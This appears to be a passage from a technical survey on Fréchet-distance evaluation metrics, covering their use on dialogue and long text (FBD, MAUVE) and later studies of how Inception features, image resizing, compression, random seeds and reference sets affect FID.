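By 2021 researchers had used the Fréchet distance on text for three years, mostly to compare GANs with language models on single sentences. That year two groups tried it on harder material. One used it to score replies in conversations and found that it agreed with human ratings better than existing metrics did. The other used it to score passages of up to about 750 words and concluded that it was unsuitable for text. The two tests measured different things, and a 2023 follow-up by the second group explains much of the conflict.

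### Ranking dialogue systems

A remark in a conversation can have many good replies, but most automatic metrics compare each generated reply with a single human one, so they give low scores to good replies that differ from it. *Assessing Dialogue Systems with Distribution Distances* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) instead compared the set of all a system's replies with the set of all human replies.

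They joined each query and its reply into one text and passed it to BERT or to RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text. They used the 768-dimensional [CLS] vector from the last layer as the feature vector and didn't train either network further. They fitted one Gaussian to the vectors of the human pairs and one to those of the system's pairs. They called the distance between the two Gaussians the Fréchet BERT Distance (FBD), the same name as the 2019 score for text generation, which used slightly different BERT features.

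Xiang and colleagues tested FBD on six collections of dialogues in which people had already rated the replies of several systems. For each collection, they computed the rank correlation between the systems' FBD and their average human ratings. They did the same for other scores, including BERTScore, which matches the words of a reply with the words of the reference reply that have the most similar vectors. The table shows the rank correlations for FBD and BERTScore with both encoders. The letters in brackets distinguish collections that different research groups built from similar conversations.

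| Collection | Samples | FBD, BERT | FBD, RoBERTa | BERTScore, BERT | BERTScore, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona(M) | 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Daily(H) | 150 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Convai2 | 150 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Empathetic | 150 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Daily(Z) | 100 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Persona(Z) | 150 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

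With RoBERTa, FBD averages 0.91 over the six collections and BERTScore averages 0.74. With BERT, the averages are 0.66 and 0.63, so FBD has almost no advantage. In the table, the larger versions of the encoders did no better on average than the base versions.

People had also rated separate qualities of the replies on Daily(Z). The rank correlation between the RoBERTa version of FBD and these ratings was 0.98 for relevance to the query, 0.52 for content and 0.43 for grammar. None of the other scores did better on grammar. This fits the 2018 tests on damaged sentences, in which the distance reacted strongly to missing topics but weakly to shuffled words.

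### The normality explanation

Xiang and colleagues suggested that RoBERTa works better because its vectors are closer to Gaussian, the distribution FBD assumes. To check this, they applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which tests whether numbers come from a normal distribution, to each of the 768 features separately and reported an average for each collection. RoBERTa's averages run from 0.68 to 0.73 and BERT's from 0.57 to 0.67, where higher values mean closer to normal.

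The results across collections don't support this explanation. The encoders differ most in normality on Persona(M) (0.57 against 0.71) and Convai2 (0.60 against 0.73), but both versions of FBD have the same rank correlation there. On Empathetic, where using RoBERTa doubles the correlation, the normality values are 0.65 and 0.68, with a standard deviation across features of almost 0.4.

RoBERTa also improved metrics that don't fit a Gaussian. It raised BERTScore's average from 0.63 to 0.74. The same paper's Precision-Recall Distance, which measures how much the human and generated distributions cover each other, rose from an average of 0.64 to 0.77. A simpler explanation is that RoBERTa's features represent these conversations better.

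Testing features one at a time would also miss most departures from a joint Gaussian. For example, if one feature is normally distributed and a second is the same number with its sign flipped at random half the time, each is exactly normal on its own, but their joint distribution isn't Gaussian because all the points lie on two crossing lines.

### What a handful of systems and 150 samples can settle

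Each correlation in the table is computed over very few systems. Xiang and colleagues list only two systems each for Daily(H), Convai2 and Empathetic, but they must have ranked more, since a rank correlation over two systems can only be 1 or −1. We can guess the number from the reported values, because with $n$ systems and no ties, rank correlations move in steps of $12/(n^3-n)$, which is 0.2 for four systems and 0.1 for five. The values fit four systems on Persona(M) and Convai2, five on Persona(Z), eight on Daily(Z), and eleven on Daily(H) and Empathetic.

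Four systems in random order give a rank correlation of 0.8 or higher one time in six. On Persona(Z), BERT's rank correlation is 0.40 and RoBERTa's is 1.00, but five systems in random order reach 0.40 or more about a quarter of the time. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the scores instead of their ranks, puts BERT ahead there, 0.92 to 0.86. This can happen when one or two systems are far from the rest and the others are nearly tied, because small changes in score then reshuffle the ranks. Even with eleven systems, the approximate 95% intervals on Empathetic overlap, at −0.25 to 0.82 for BERT and 0.54 to 0.96 for RoBERTa. The best evidence for the RoBERTa version is that it did well on all six collections.

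The samples are also few for vectors with 768 features, but some comparisons are still possible. If both sets come from the same distribution, with total variance $V$, the squared gap between their sample means averages $2V/n$, or about 1.3% of $V$ for 150 samples in each set. A system whose replies produce a much larger gap, for example by ignoring the query, will stand out. Using the same queries in both sets helps further, because an unusual query then affects both means.

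The covariances are different, because 150 vectors vary in at most 149 of the 768 directions. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, and we draw 150 human and 150 generated vectors. A perfect system then scores about 980 on average. A system with the right mean but only a seventh of the right variance gets a lower (better) score of about 670, even though it gives nearly the same answer every time. Real features are correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but it still favours systems that fall back on stock replies.

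With samples this small, FBD can separate systems whose replies differ clearly on average, but it can't reliably rank similar systems or measure how varied a system's replies are, and the size of the score means little. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) reduces this problem in one analysis by first projecting the features onto the 128 directions in which human texts vary most.

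### Three formulas with similar names

FID is the squared gap between the means plus the covariance term. Montahaei and colleagues took the square root of that whole sum in 2019. The formula that Xiang and colleagues print has no square root over the sum, but it also leaves the gap between the means unsquared:

$$\|m_1 - m_2\| + \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

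Two invented systems show the effect. System A has a mean gap of 3 and a covariance term of 1, and System B has a mean gap of 1 and a covariance term of 5.

| Formula | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (2017) | 9 + 1 = 10 | 1 + 5 = 6 | B |
| FBD for text generation (2019) | √10 ≈ 3.2 | √6 ≈ 2.4 | B |
| FBD for dialogue (2021), as printed | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 5 = 6 | A |

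Leaving only the mean gap unsquared can change the ranking, unlike taking the square root of the whole sum, and it makes the ranking depend on the units of the features. If we divide every feature by 10, the mean gaps shrink tenfold and the covariance terms a hundredfold. System A then scores 0.31 and System B 0.15 on the 2021 formula, so B is now better.

The missing square may be a misprint. Xiang and colleagues cite Dowson and Landau for the distance, and *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* describes their score as the squared distance. Either way, FBD values computed with different formulas aren't comparable.

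### Does the gap grow with length?

In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied longer texts. They gave GPT-2, a language model that comes in four sizes, the first 35 tokens of a web page and let it continue up to 1,024 tokens in total, about 750 words. For each setting, they generated 5,000 texts and compared them with the 5,000 original pages. The encoder was GPT-2 large, the second-largest of the four models.

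A language model has to choose each next token from its predicted probabilities, and the method matters:

- Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, and its output soon starts repeating itself.
- Ancestral sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which now and then produces a very unlikely one.
- Nucleus sampling also draws at random, but only from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a set share, such as 95%.

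Long generated texts tend to wander off topic and lose coherence, so Pillutla and colleagues expected the gap between generated and human text to grow with length. They cut the texts at various lengths and computed the Fréchet distance at each. The distance instead shrank as the texts got longer, for nucleus sampling at all four model sizes and for ancestral sampling with the largest model. They concluded that the distance is "not suitable as an evaluation metric for text".

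They had taken the expected trend from earlier research and didn't ask people to rate texts of different lengths. There is a good mathematical reason to expect that trend, though. Someone guessing whether a text is human or generated can always ignore the second half, so seeing more of the text can't make the two sources harder to tell apart. The exact values of measures of how well the sources can be told apart, such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, therefore never fall as the texts get longer.

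This rule doesn't apply to the Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart the feature vectors are. Suppose a single feature is normally distributed for both human and generated texts. For short texts the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, and for long texts the means are 0.8 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5. The Fréchet distance falls from 1 to 0.64 as the texts get longer, even though the two groups become easier to tell apart. The best possible classifier's error rate falls from 31% to 21%.

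### How MAUVE works

Pillutla and colleagues proposed a new score, MAUVE, that compares how often each kind of text occurs. They compute it in five steps:

1. Turn every human and generated text into a feature vector with GPT-2 large.
2. Put the vectors of both sets together, keep the main directions of variation (enough for 90% of the variance), scale each vector to length 1, and sort them into 500 clusters of similar vectors.
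3. Count what share of the human texts falls into each cluster, which gives a list of frequencies $P$, and do the same for the generated texts, which gives $Q$.
4. Mix the two lists into $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$ for many values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. For each mixture, compute the KL divergences of $P$ and $Q$ from it.
5. Turn each pair of divergences into a point on a curve, and take the area under the curve as the score.

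The KL divergence of $P$ from $R$ is the sum over clusters of $P_j \log(P_j/R_j)$. It would be infinite if we compared $P$ with $Q$ directly and some cluster contained human texts but no generated ones. The mixture contains every cluster that either set uses, so this can't happen. The points on the curve are

$$\Big(e^{-5\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)},\; e^{-5\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)}\Big).$$

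The first coordinate is low when the generator often produces texts that people rarely write, and the second is low when people write texts that the generator rarely produces. Replacing the factor 5 with another value changes the score but not the order of the points.

If both sets have the same frequencies, every divergence is 0 and MAUVE is 1. If the sets share no clusters, the points are $\big((1-\lambda)^5, \lambda^5\big)$ and the area is 1/252, the lowest possible score, or about 0.004. If human texts are split evenly between two clusters and the generator writes texts from only one of them, MAUVE is about 0.28.

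Unlike the Fréchet distance, MAUVE does not depend on how far apart the clusters are. Two sets that share no clusters score 0.004 whether their texts differ slightly or completely. But MAUVE can detect differences that leave the mean and covariance unchanged, if the clusters are fine enough.

On the length test, MAUVE fell as the texts got longer at all four model sizes, as Pillutla and colleagues expected. It also ordered the decoding methods as they expected, with scores for the largest GPT-2 of 0.016 for greedy decoding, 0.882 for ancestral sampling and 0.940 for nucleus sampling. MAUVE has weaknesses too. *SOL* (2026) found that it depends on the numbers of samples and clusters, and *GEMCo* (2026) got a MAUVE of only 0.06 between the shorter and longer halves of the same set of real messages, so a difference in length alone can make it very low.

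### Gaussian fit, last-token vector or sample size

The Fréchet distance and MAUVE differ in several ways at once, so the 2021 test couldn't show which difference mattered. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, separated some of them by repeating the length test with scores in between:

| Score | Fits Gaussians | What it compares | Gap grows with length |
|---|---|---|---|
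| Fréchet distance | Yes | Distances between vectors | No |
| Optimal transport between the samples | No | Distances between vectors | No |
| Optimal transport between clusters | No | Distances between cluster centres | Yes |
| MAUVE with fitted Gaussians | Yes | Probabilities | Yes |
| MAUVE with clusters | No | Probabilities | Yes |

Optimal transport between the samples is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two sets of 5,000 vectors, without a Gaussian fit. It had the same fault as the Fréchet distance, while a version of MAUVE that does fit Gaussians had the right trend, so the Gaussian fit probably did not cause the fault. However, the Gaussian version of MAUVE used only the 5 or 10 main directions of variation and became much less accurate with 100, so it differed from the Fréchet distance in more than the final comparison.

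The likelier cause is that the Fréchet distance adds up squared distances between raw vectors. If the vectors of all texts, human and generated, move closer together as the texts get longer, the distance can shrink while the texts become easier to tell apart, as in the example with one feature. Pillutla and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their results for the transport cost between clusters fit it. Across eight GPT-2 settings, the cost was between 682 and 792 for the raw samples and below 0.2 for the clusters. Squared distances between vectors of length 1 can't exceed 4, so the clustered version evidently used the rescaled vectors from MAUVE's second step. They suggest that clustering itself makes the estimate more stable, but the rescaling could also have corrected the trend.

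The last-token vector can't be the whole explanation either. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so only the output at the last token depends on the entire text, and people usually use it as the summary. Both scores started from the same vectors, and MAUVE showed the expected trend, so the vectors contain the necessary information. But their spread may change with text length, which would affect the Fréchet distance much more than a score that rescales them. MAUVE also showed the trend when the 2023 team replaced GPT-2's vectors with plain averages of word vectors. They didn't report the Fréchet distance for those averages, so it's still unclear how much the choice of vector contributed.

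Sample size can't create the trend by itself, because every length had 5,000 texts. But the sample-size bias grows with the variance of the features, so if the vectors get closer together as the texts get longer, the bias shrinks and exaggerates the fall. Pillutla and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 texts per set for MAUVE, because with fewer it tends to make a generator look too good. The bias in the Fréchet distance instead makes a generator look worse. By the 1,000-text standard, the dialogue collections with 60 to 150 samples would be too small for either score.

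### Ranking generators at a fixed length

The 2021 conclusion was broader than the test behind it, which compared texts of different lengths. Researchers more often want to know which of several generators is better at the same length. The 2023 follow-up has data for this comparison. In one of its studies, 214 crowd workers chose which of two continuations seemed more likely to be written by a human. A statistical model turned their choices into one score per generator, and original human text scored 47.3.

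| GPT-2 model and decoding | Fréchet distance | MAUVE | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest, nucleus | 132.9 | 0.955 | 15.7 |
| Large, nucleus | 133.6 | 0.952 | 12.6 |
| Medium, nucleus | 140.2 | 0.936 | −3.4 |
| Largest, ancestral | 146.6 | 0.908 | 9.0 |
| Small, nucleus | 148.4 | 0.906 | −15.8 |
| Large, ancestral | 153.4 | 0.878 | −6.9 |
| Small, ancestral | 199.6 | 0.655 | −27.5 |
| Medium, ancestral | 225.0 | 0.446 | −30.8 |

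The Fréchet distance and MAUVE put the eight generators in the same order. Both have a rank correlation of 0.95 with the human scores, and differ from them on two pairs, where they rank a smaller model with nucleus sampling above a larger one with ancestral sampling. The automatic scores used texts of up to 1,024 tokens and the workers saw at most 256, so the comparison is not exact, but this mismatch affects both scores equally. These generators are also easier to rank than many compared in practice, because they differ widely in quality.

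This result agrees with the dialogue study. When the texts have similar lengths, the distance can rank generators about as well as MAUVE, at least when the differences are large. The length test does rule out comparing distances across texts of different lengths, for example to decide whether a model writes better paragraphs than pages.

Pillutla and colleagues instead attributed the failure to the fact that text unfolds over time and a single image does not. They found that both MAUVE and the Fréchet distance work on images. When they varied how much a face generator's output could differ from its average face, the two scores ranked the five settings in the same order.

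*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to producing synthetic data that protects privacy, notes that MAUVE has since become widely used for text. Researchers have also kept using the Fréchet distance. *SynthTextEval* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating synthetic text, includes both metrics. It gives the Fréchet distance with FID's squared formula and calls it FID.

The Fréchet distance has also been used where MAUVE is impractical. *Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation* (Chan, Ni and colleagues, 2022) compares a model's captions for a picture with captions that people wrote for it. Each picture has at most a few dozen captions, too few to estimate the cluster frequencies that MAUVE compares. The alternatives the paper proposes include a Fréchet distance and an MMD, both on BERT features. With so few captions, the covariances are almost meaningless, so this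 Fréchet distance can reliably compare little more than the captions' average features.

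## 2022 to 2026: which image network and which of its layers

Researchers who scored text with the Fréchet distance changed encoders almost every year, but image researchers kept the 2015 Inception network so that new scores would stay comparable with published ones. From 2021, several groups examined how this network affects FID. They found that the score can differ a lot between sets of images that look the same, and can improve while the images get worse.

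### What Inception's training leaves out

Inception's features only need to separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the network can discard anything that doesn't distinguish one class from another.

The 2,048 features are also very close to the network's class predictions. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, point out that the network computes its class scores from them in a single step:

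$$s = Wx + b.$$

Here $x$ is the feature vector, $W$ has one row of weights per class, $b$ is a list of constants, and $s$ has one score per class. If a set of images has feature mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, its class scores have mean $Wm + b$ and covariance $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. So two sets with an FID of 0 also have the same mean and covariance of class scores. Across many training stages of StyleGAN2, the successor of the face generator StyleGAN, the Fréchet distance computed on class scores correlated almost perfectly with ordinary FID.

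This is a problem when images show things that ImageNet has no class for, such as human faces. To find which parts of a portrait affect FID most, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the mean and covariance for 49,999 generated images, added one more image, and measured how sensitive FID was to each cell of Inception's 8 by 8 grid. On portraits like those in FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs, the most influential regions were typically outside the face, where the network's top class, such as "seat belt" or "bow tie", would appear. On pictures of cats, which ImageNet covers with several classes, the influential regions matched the animal much better. As a check, the team added noise to half of each picture's pixels, and FID rose more when they chose the influential half.

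To get a very low FID, a portrait generator has to produce seat belts and bow ties about as often as they appear in the real portraits, while flaws in the faces can affect the score less.

### Earlier layers

One way to depend less on the classes is to take the features from an earlier point in the network. pytorch-fid offers three such options besides the standard one:

| Number of features | Where they come from |
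|---|---|
| 64 | First max-pooling layer |
| 192 | Second max-pooling layer |
| 768 | Just before an auxiliary classifier that only serves training |
| 2,048 | Final average pooling (standard FID) |

Early layers respond to small patterns such as edges, colours and textures, and the program averages each response over the whole image. A score with 64 features mostly compares how much of each pattern the two sets contain, and is a poor measure of whether the patterns form a face.

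Scores from different layers aren't on the same scale, because the distance adds up contributions from all features. If two sets have equal covariances and their means differ by 0.1 in every feature, the distance is 0.64 with 64 features and 20.48 with 2,048. The typical size of the feature values also changes from layer to layer, and the distance grows with the square of that size.

The sample-size bias also differs between layers. For a perfect generator with uncorrelated features of variance 1, the approximation from 2018 gives a bias of about 0.02 for 64 features and 50,000 images, 0.19 for 192 features, 3.0 for 768 and 21 for 2,048. People choose the early layers for small datasets because the bias is smaller and because 65 images are enough for a nonsingular covariance of 64 features. But an FID of 1, which would be excellent with the standard layer, could be poor with 64 features.

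Spatial FID (sFID) uses mixed 6/conv, a layer from the middle of the network. It keeps a few of that layer's feature maps without averaging them over the image, so it can reflect whether things are in the right place. It still relies on a network trained to classify ImageNet images. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues tested it among other scores in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023).

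### Resizing and compression

Before computing features, an FID program must resize each image to 299 by 299 pixels. When a 1,024-pixel portrait shrinks to that size, each new pixel covers about 3.4 old ones in each direction and should be an average over all of them. The resizing functions in the usual TensorFlow and PyTorch versions of FID blend only the nearest two in each direction. This makes fine details such as hair jagged or noisy, an error called aliasing. PIL, a Python imaging library, avoids the problem by widening its filter as the image shrinks.

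Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) measured the effect on FFHQ in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*. They took PIL's bicubic filter as the correct method and compared it with four others.

| Resizing method | Real portraits against the same portraits resized correctly | StyleGAN2 images against correctly resized portraits | StyleGAN2 images, both sets resized by this method |
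|---|---|---|---|
| PIL, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel only | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

The first column of scores compares photographs with themselves, so a distance of more than 4 comes from the software alone. The middle column gives the scores when a researcher downloads a published reference and resizes the generated images with another program. If both sets are resized with the same crude function, the score drops slightly below the correct one, probably because aliasing hides some of the differences between real and generated images.

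JPEG compression, which saves space by discarding detail that people hardly notice, also affects FID. Parmar and colleagues saved 256-pixel FFHQ portraits as JPEGs at PIL's default quality of 75 and measured an FID of about 21 between these files and the uncompressed originals. StyleGAN2 scored about 3, and recent methods differed from each other by less than 1. The compressed real photographs therefore scored much worse than StyleGAN2's generated images. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers changed FID by less than 0.01.

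Compression can also improve the score. The LSUN photographs of churches are JPEG files of quality 75. A StyleGAN2 trained on them had an FID of 4.00 with uncompressed output images and 3.48 with images saved as JPEG of quality 87. The generator had learned to reproduce only part of the compression pattern, and saving its images as JPEG added some of the rest.

Parmar and colleagues released clean-fid so that everyone could compute FID with the same steps, and recommended storing training images without lossy compression. But clean-fid can't undo earlier processing of the training images. When they shrank FFHQ to 256 pixels for training, StyleGAN2 reached an FID of 6.21 on correctly resized portraits and 4.82 on crudely resized ones, although the evaluation was the same. They suspect that correct resizing preserves more detail, which makes the images harder for the generator to match. Later,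 Stein and colleagues got 5.30 for a generator with a published score of 4.30, and traced the whole gap to the filter that each team had used to shrink FFHQ. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored one StyleGAN2 on FFHQ and got 5.30 with TensorFlow's Inception weights and 3.69 with PyTorch's.

### Matching ImageNet classes without better images

If FID depends so much on class predictions, selecting generated images with the right predictions could lower it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this in two ways, without changing the generator.

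*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* counted how often each class was Inception's top prediction among 50,000 real photographs. It then drew images from StyleGAN2 and discarded any whose top predicted class had already reached its count among the photographs. This lowered FID by 8% to 11%.

In the other, more thorough method, they generated 250,000 images, gave each a weight, and adjusted the weights by gradient descent to bring the weighted mean and covariance of the images' features as close as possible to those of the real images. They then drew 50,000 images, using the weights as probabilities. As a control, they computed the Fréchet distance on features from CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, without ImageNet's labels.

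| Dataset | FID, random images | FID, classes matched | FID, weighted images | CLIP distance, random images | CLIP distance, weighted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (faces) | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 | 2.76 | 2.64 |
| LSUN Cat | 8.25 | 7.37 | 3.05 | 8.94 | 7.98 |
| LSUN Car | 5.65 | 5.17 | 2.11 | 7.75 | 7.33 |
| LSUN Places | 12.96 | 11.76 | 3.59 | 16.35 | 14.54 |
| AFHQ-v2 Dog | 10.25 | 9.39 | 5.92 | 4.25 | 4.04 |

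The weighting cut FID by 42% to 72%, normally a major improvement, but the pictures looked about the same. Visible flaws were about as common in the images with the highest weights as in those with the lowest. The CLIP distance fell by 4% to 11%, so the pictures may have improved slightly. It fell by about 40% in another experiment, where the pictures visibly improved.

For FFHQ, the researchers also matched only the few most likely classes of each image, and FID still fell sharply. Matching the same number of classes from the middle of the ranking had much less effect. Most of the reduction thus comes from matching the combinations of objects that Inception ranks as most likely, whether or not the picture contains them.

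Replacing the Fréchet distance but keeping Inception doesn't help. The same weighted images lowered KID by 87% to 96%. They lowered an MMD with a bell-shaped kernel by about as much, although this measure in principle responds to any difference between two feature distributions. The problem therefore comes from Inception's features, not the Gaussian fit.

Something similar can happen without anyone deliberately selecting images. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose classifier builds on a network pretrained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2 on FFHQ at about the same FID and variety. Projected FastGAN's faces were much more distorted, and StyleGAN2 also scored clearly better on the CLIP distance. The pretrained network had probably led the generator to reproduce ImageNet-like details that affect FID but don't matter to people.

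They still consider FID reliable for following a single training run, spotting failures and tuning small settings. Comparing generators with very different designs or training methods is risky, especially if only one of them used ImageNet during training.

### Human viewers and the case for DINOv2

Stein and colleagues ran a human study of 41 generators trained on four datasets (CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FFHQ and LSUN's bedrooms), drawing 100,000 images from each generator. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 responses. In each trial they saw either a generated image or a training photograph and decided whether it was real. The share of wrong answers, called the human error rate, is higher for generators that produce more realistic images.

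Diffusion models had the highest human error rate on three of the four datasets and were level with GANs on FFHQ. FID often ranked GANs above diffusion models. On the bedroom dataset, for example, a GAN had the best FID (1.79, against 2.20 for the best diffusion model), although participants found diffusion models more realistic overall. Outside CIFAR-10, none of the common scores based on Inception features correlated strongly with the human error rate.

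The team then computed 17 scores with nine encoders. For any one encoder, the Fréchet distance, FID∞ and the kernel distance that KID uses ranked the generators almost identically. Replacing the encoder changed the ranking far more. The distances agreed with viewers much better on features from DINOv2, the larger version of CLIP, and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on a larger version of ImageNet, had the same narrow focus on single objects as Inception, so using a better classifier doesn't solve the problem.

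Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2. Its maps of influential image regions covered both the important objects and the rest of the scene, whereas CLIP's concentrated on a few main objects, probably because the captions CLIP was trained on rarely describe texture or fine detail.

Variety doesn't explain the disagreement between FID and human judges. As with text, people who judge one picture at a time can't notice missing variety, so if diffusion models produced less varied images than GANs, their worse FID would be correct. Stein and colleagues checked this on ImageNet with the Vendi score, which measures how different the images within a class are from each other. GigaGAN, a large GAN, had a better FID than most diffusion models there, but its variety was further from that of real photographs.

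Variety did matter for one diffusion model, DiT, which has a guidance setting that makes each image more typical of its class. With strong guidance, its images looked more realistic to participants but were less varied, and its FID rose from 2.80 to 17.24. Its distance on DINOv2 features also got worse but was still very good compared with those of other models. The DINOv2 distance gives more weight to realism than to variety, so a user who cares mainly about variety needs a separate measure.

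The evidence for DINOv2 comes from only 8 to 13 generators per dataset, and the researchers chose the encoder using the same human answers they used to validate it. They tested only photographs of recognisable things and say that medical and astronomical images are an open question. No version of the Fréchet distance detects copying. Most of the CIFAR-10 generators reproduced some training images almost pixel for pixel, and the researchers had to search for the copies directly.

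### CMMD

In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana and colleagues at Google Research (2024) propose changing both the network and the distance. They argue that Inception poorly represents the varied output of text-to-image generators, that the Gaussian assumption is wrong, and that FID needs too many images.

Inception features of standard datasets failed tests of multivariate normality, so the Gaussian assumption is false. This was expected, because the features are never negative and tests on tens of thousands of images detect even small deviations. The tests don't show how much the false assumption changes the scores.

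As the coin example showed, the distance can be 0 for distributions with different shapes. The team's own example, in the *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (2024), compares a round normal distribution with four equally likely normal clusters, centred to the right, above, to the left and below. If the clusters are just narrow enough to offset the spread of their centres, the Fréchet distance is exactly 0.

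In their image experiments, stronger distortions sometimes lowered FID. Parmar's compressed church pictures are a mild example of this. FID also contradicted human ratings and did not track gradual improvements in image quality.

The replacement, CMMD (CLIP maximum mean discrepancy), uses CLIP features and an MMD with the kernel

$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2h^2}\Big),$$

where the width $h$ sets how close two vectors must be to count as similar. Like KID, CMMD has an unbiased estimator and doesn't fit a Gaussian, and it needs fewer images than FID. It behaved consistently in the tests where FID didn't.

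CMMD replaces both the network and the distance, so its success doesn't show which change mattered. The earlier results suggest that the network mattered more, since distances of the CMMD type were just as easy to fool on Inception features. However, *M3-Score* points out that CLIP was trained on natural images, so its features may be unsuitable for evaluating X-rays.

### Reference sets and random seeds

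None of these proposals has replaced FID, which Dufour, Efros and Pérez call the "de facto arbiter of image generation" in *The FID Lottery* (2026). Many researchers now report other scores next to it. For example, *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), a paper on faster image generation, also reports CMMD and ImageReward. New alternatives keep appearing, such as the Monge Inception Distance from 2026, which *What FID Hides* cites.

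Dufour and colleagues trained several hundred copies of one type of generator on ImageNet, changing only the random seeds. Training again with a new seed moved FID 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same trained model. The scores typically varied by 1% to 2%, and larger models or more computing power hardly reduced this. They recommend treating any gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive and reporting an error bar over several training runs. At an FID of 2, that threshold is 0.026, which is smaller than many gaps in published tables.

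The reference set can decide whether FID rises or falls, even with a good network and many seeds. Lee and Pak's *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* tests this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model, by increasing the number of sampling steps, which gradually remove noise, from 15 to 50. More steps generally raised the score from ImageReward, the model of human preferences. FID fell against two sets of faces, rose against COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, and showed an intermediate trend against MJHQ-30K, a set of images chosen for their looks. The trend also depended on the reference set with DINOv2 features or KID.

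They explain the pattern by how tightly the reference features cluster. FID mainly follows precision (the share of generated images that lie close to real ones) when the reference set is tightly clustered, and recall (the share of real images that have generated ones nearby) when it is scattered. Recall can fall as individual images improve. With only six reference sets, it is hard to tell whether the pattern depends on clustering or simply on whether the images are faces, because the two tightly clustered sets are the two sets of faces. Among the other four, MJHQ-30K is more scattered than COCO, yet FID rose less against it.

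### One direction out of 2,048

Lee continued this work in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, October 2026), which breaks the distance into parts to find out which differences between the images produce it.

They use the pairing behind the formula, which moves each point $x$ of the first Gaussian to $T(x) = m_2 + S(x - m_1)$. Here $m_1$ and $\Sigma_1$ describe the real images, and $m_2$ and $\Sigma_2$ the generated ones. The Fréchet distance is the average squared length of the move, $x - T(x)$. Now pick any direction in feature space, as a vector $w$ of length 1, and count only the part of each move along it:

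$$D(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(w^{\top}(x - T(x)))^2\big].$$

This is the distance along one direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of a move is the sum of its squared parts along any complete set of perpendicular directions. The same is true of the averages, so for 2,048 perpendicular directions

$$\text{FID} = D(w_1) + D(w_2) + \dots + D(w_{2048}).$$

To find the directions with the largest shares, Lee and Kim collect the moves in one matrix,

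$$M = (m_1-m_2)(m_1-m_2)^{\top} + (I-S)\,\Sigma_1\,(I-S),$$

for which $D(w) = w^{\top}Mw$. The eigenvectors of $M$, ordered by eigenvalue, are the directions they want. The eigenvalues are the shares, and they add up to the FID.

In the example where one cloud has correlation 0 and the other 0.8, the distance was 0.42. The diagonal along which the second cloud is stretched contributes $(1-\sqrt{1.8})^2 \approx 0.12$, and the other diagonal contributes $(1-\sqrt{0.2})^2 \approx 0.31$. If we split the distance along the two original coordinates instead, each share is 0.21, even though each coordinate on its own has exactly the same distribution in both clouds. A direction's share is the part of the total squared movement from one cloud to the other that falls along that direction, so it can be larger than the distance between the clouds viewed along that direction alone.

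Lee and Kim applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 sampling steps. The FID between 30,000 generated images and 30,000 COCO photographs with the same captions was 14.6. If the FID were spread evenly across directions, each would account for 0.05% of it.

| Direction | Share of FID | Reading | Generated images compared with COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | Simplicity of composition | Average shifted towards simple pictures with one subject |
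| 2 | 3.8% | Brightness, weather, indoors or outdoors | Same average, 0.56 times the variance |
| 3 | 2.5% | Food | Same average, 1.16 times the variance |

To describe the directions in words, the researchers used CLIP. They wrote 24 pairs of opposite descriptions, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. For each pair, they picked the 10% of COCO photographs that best matched each description and took the difference between the two groups' average Inception features. They then looked for the combination of a few of these differences that was closest to each eigenvector. The CLIP concepts didn't fit the third direction, so they used Inception's class weights, which linked it to dishes such as mashed potato and burrito.

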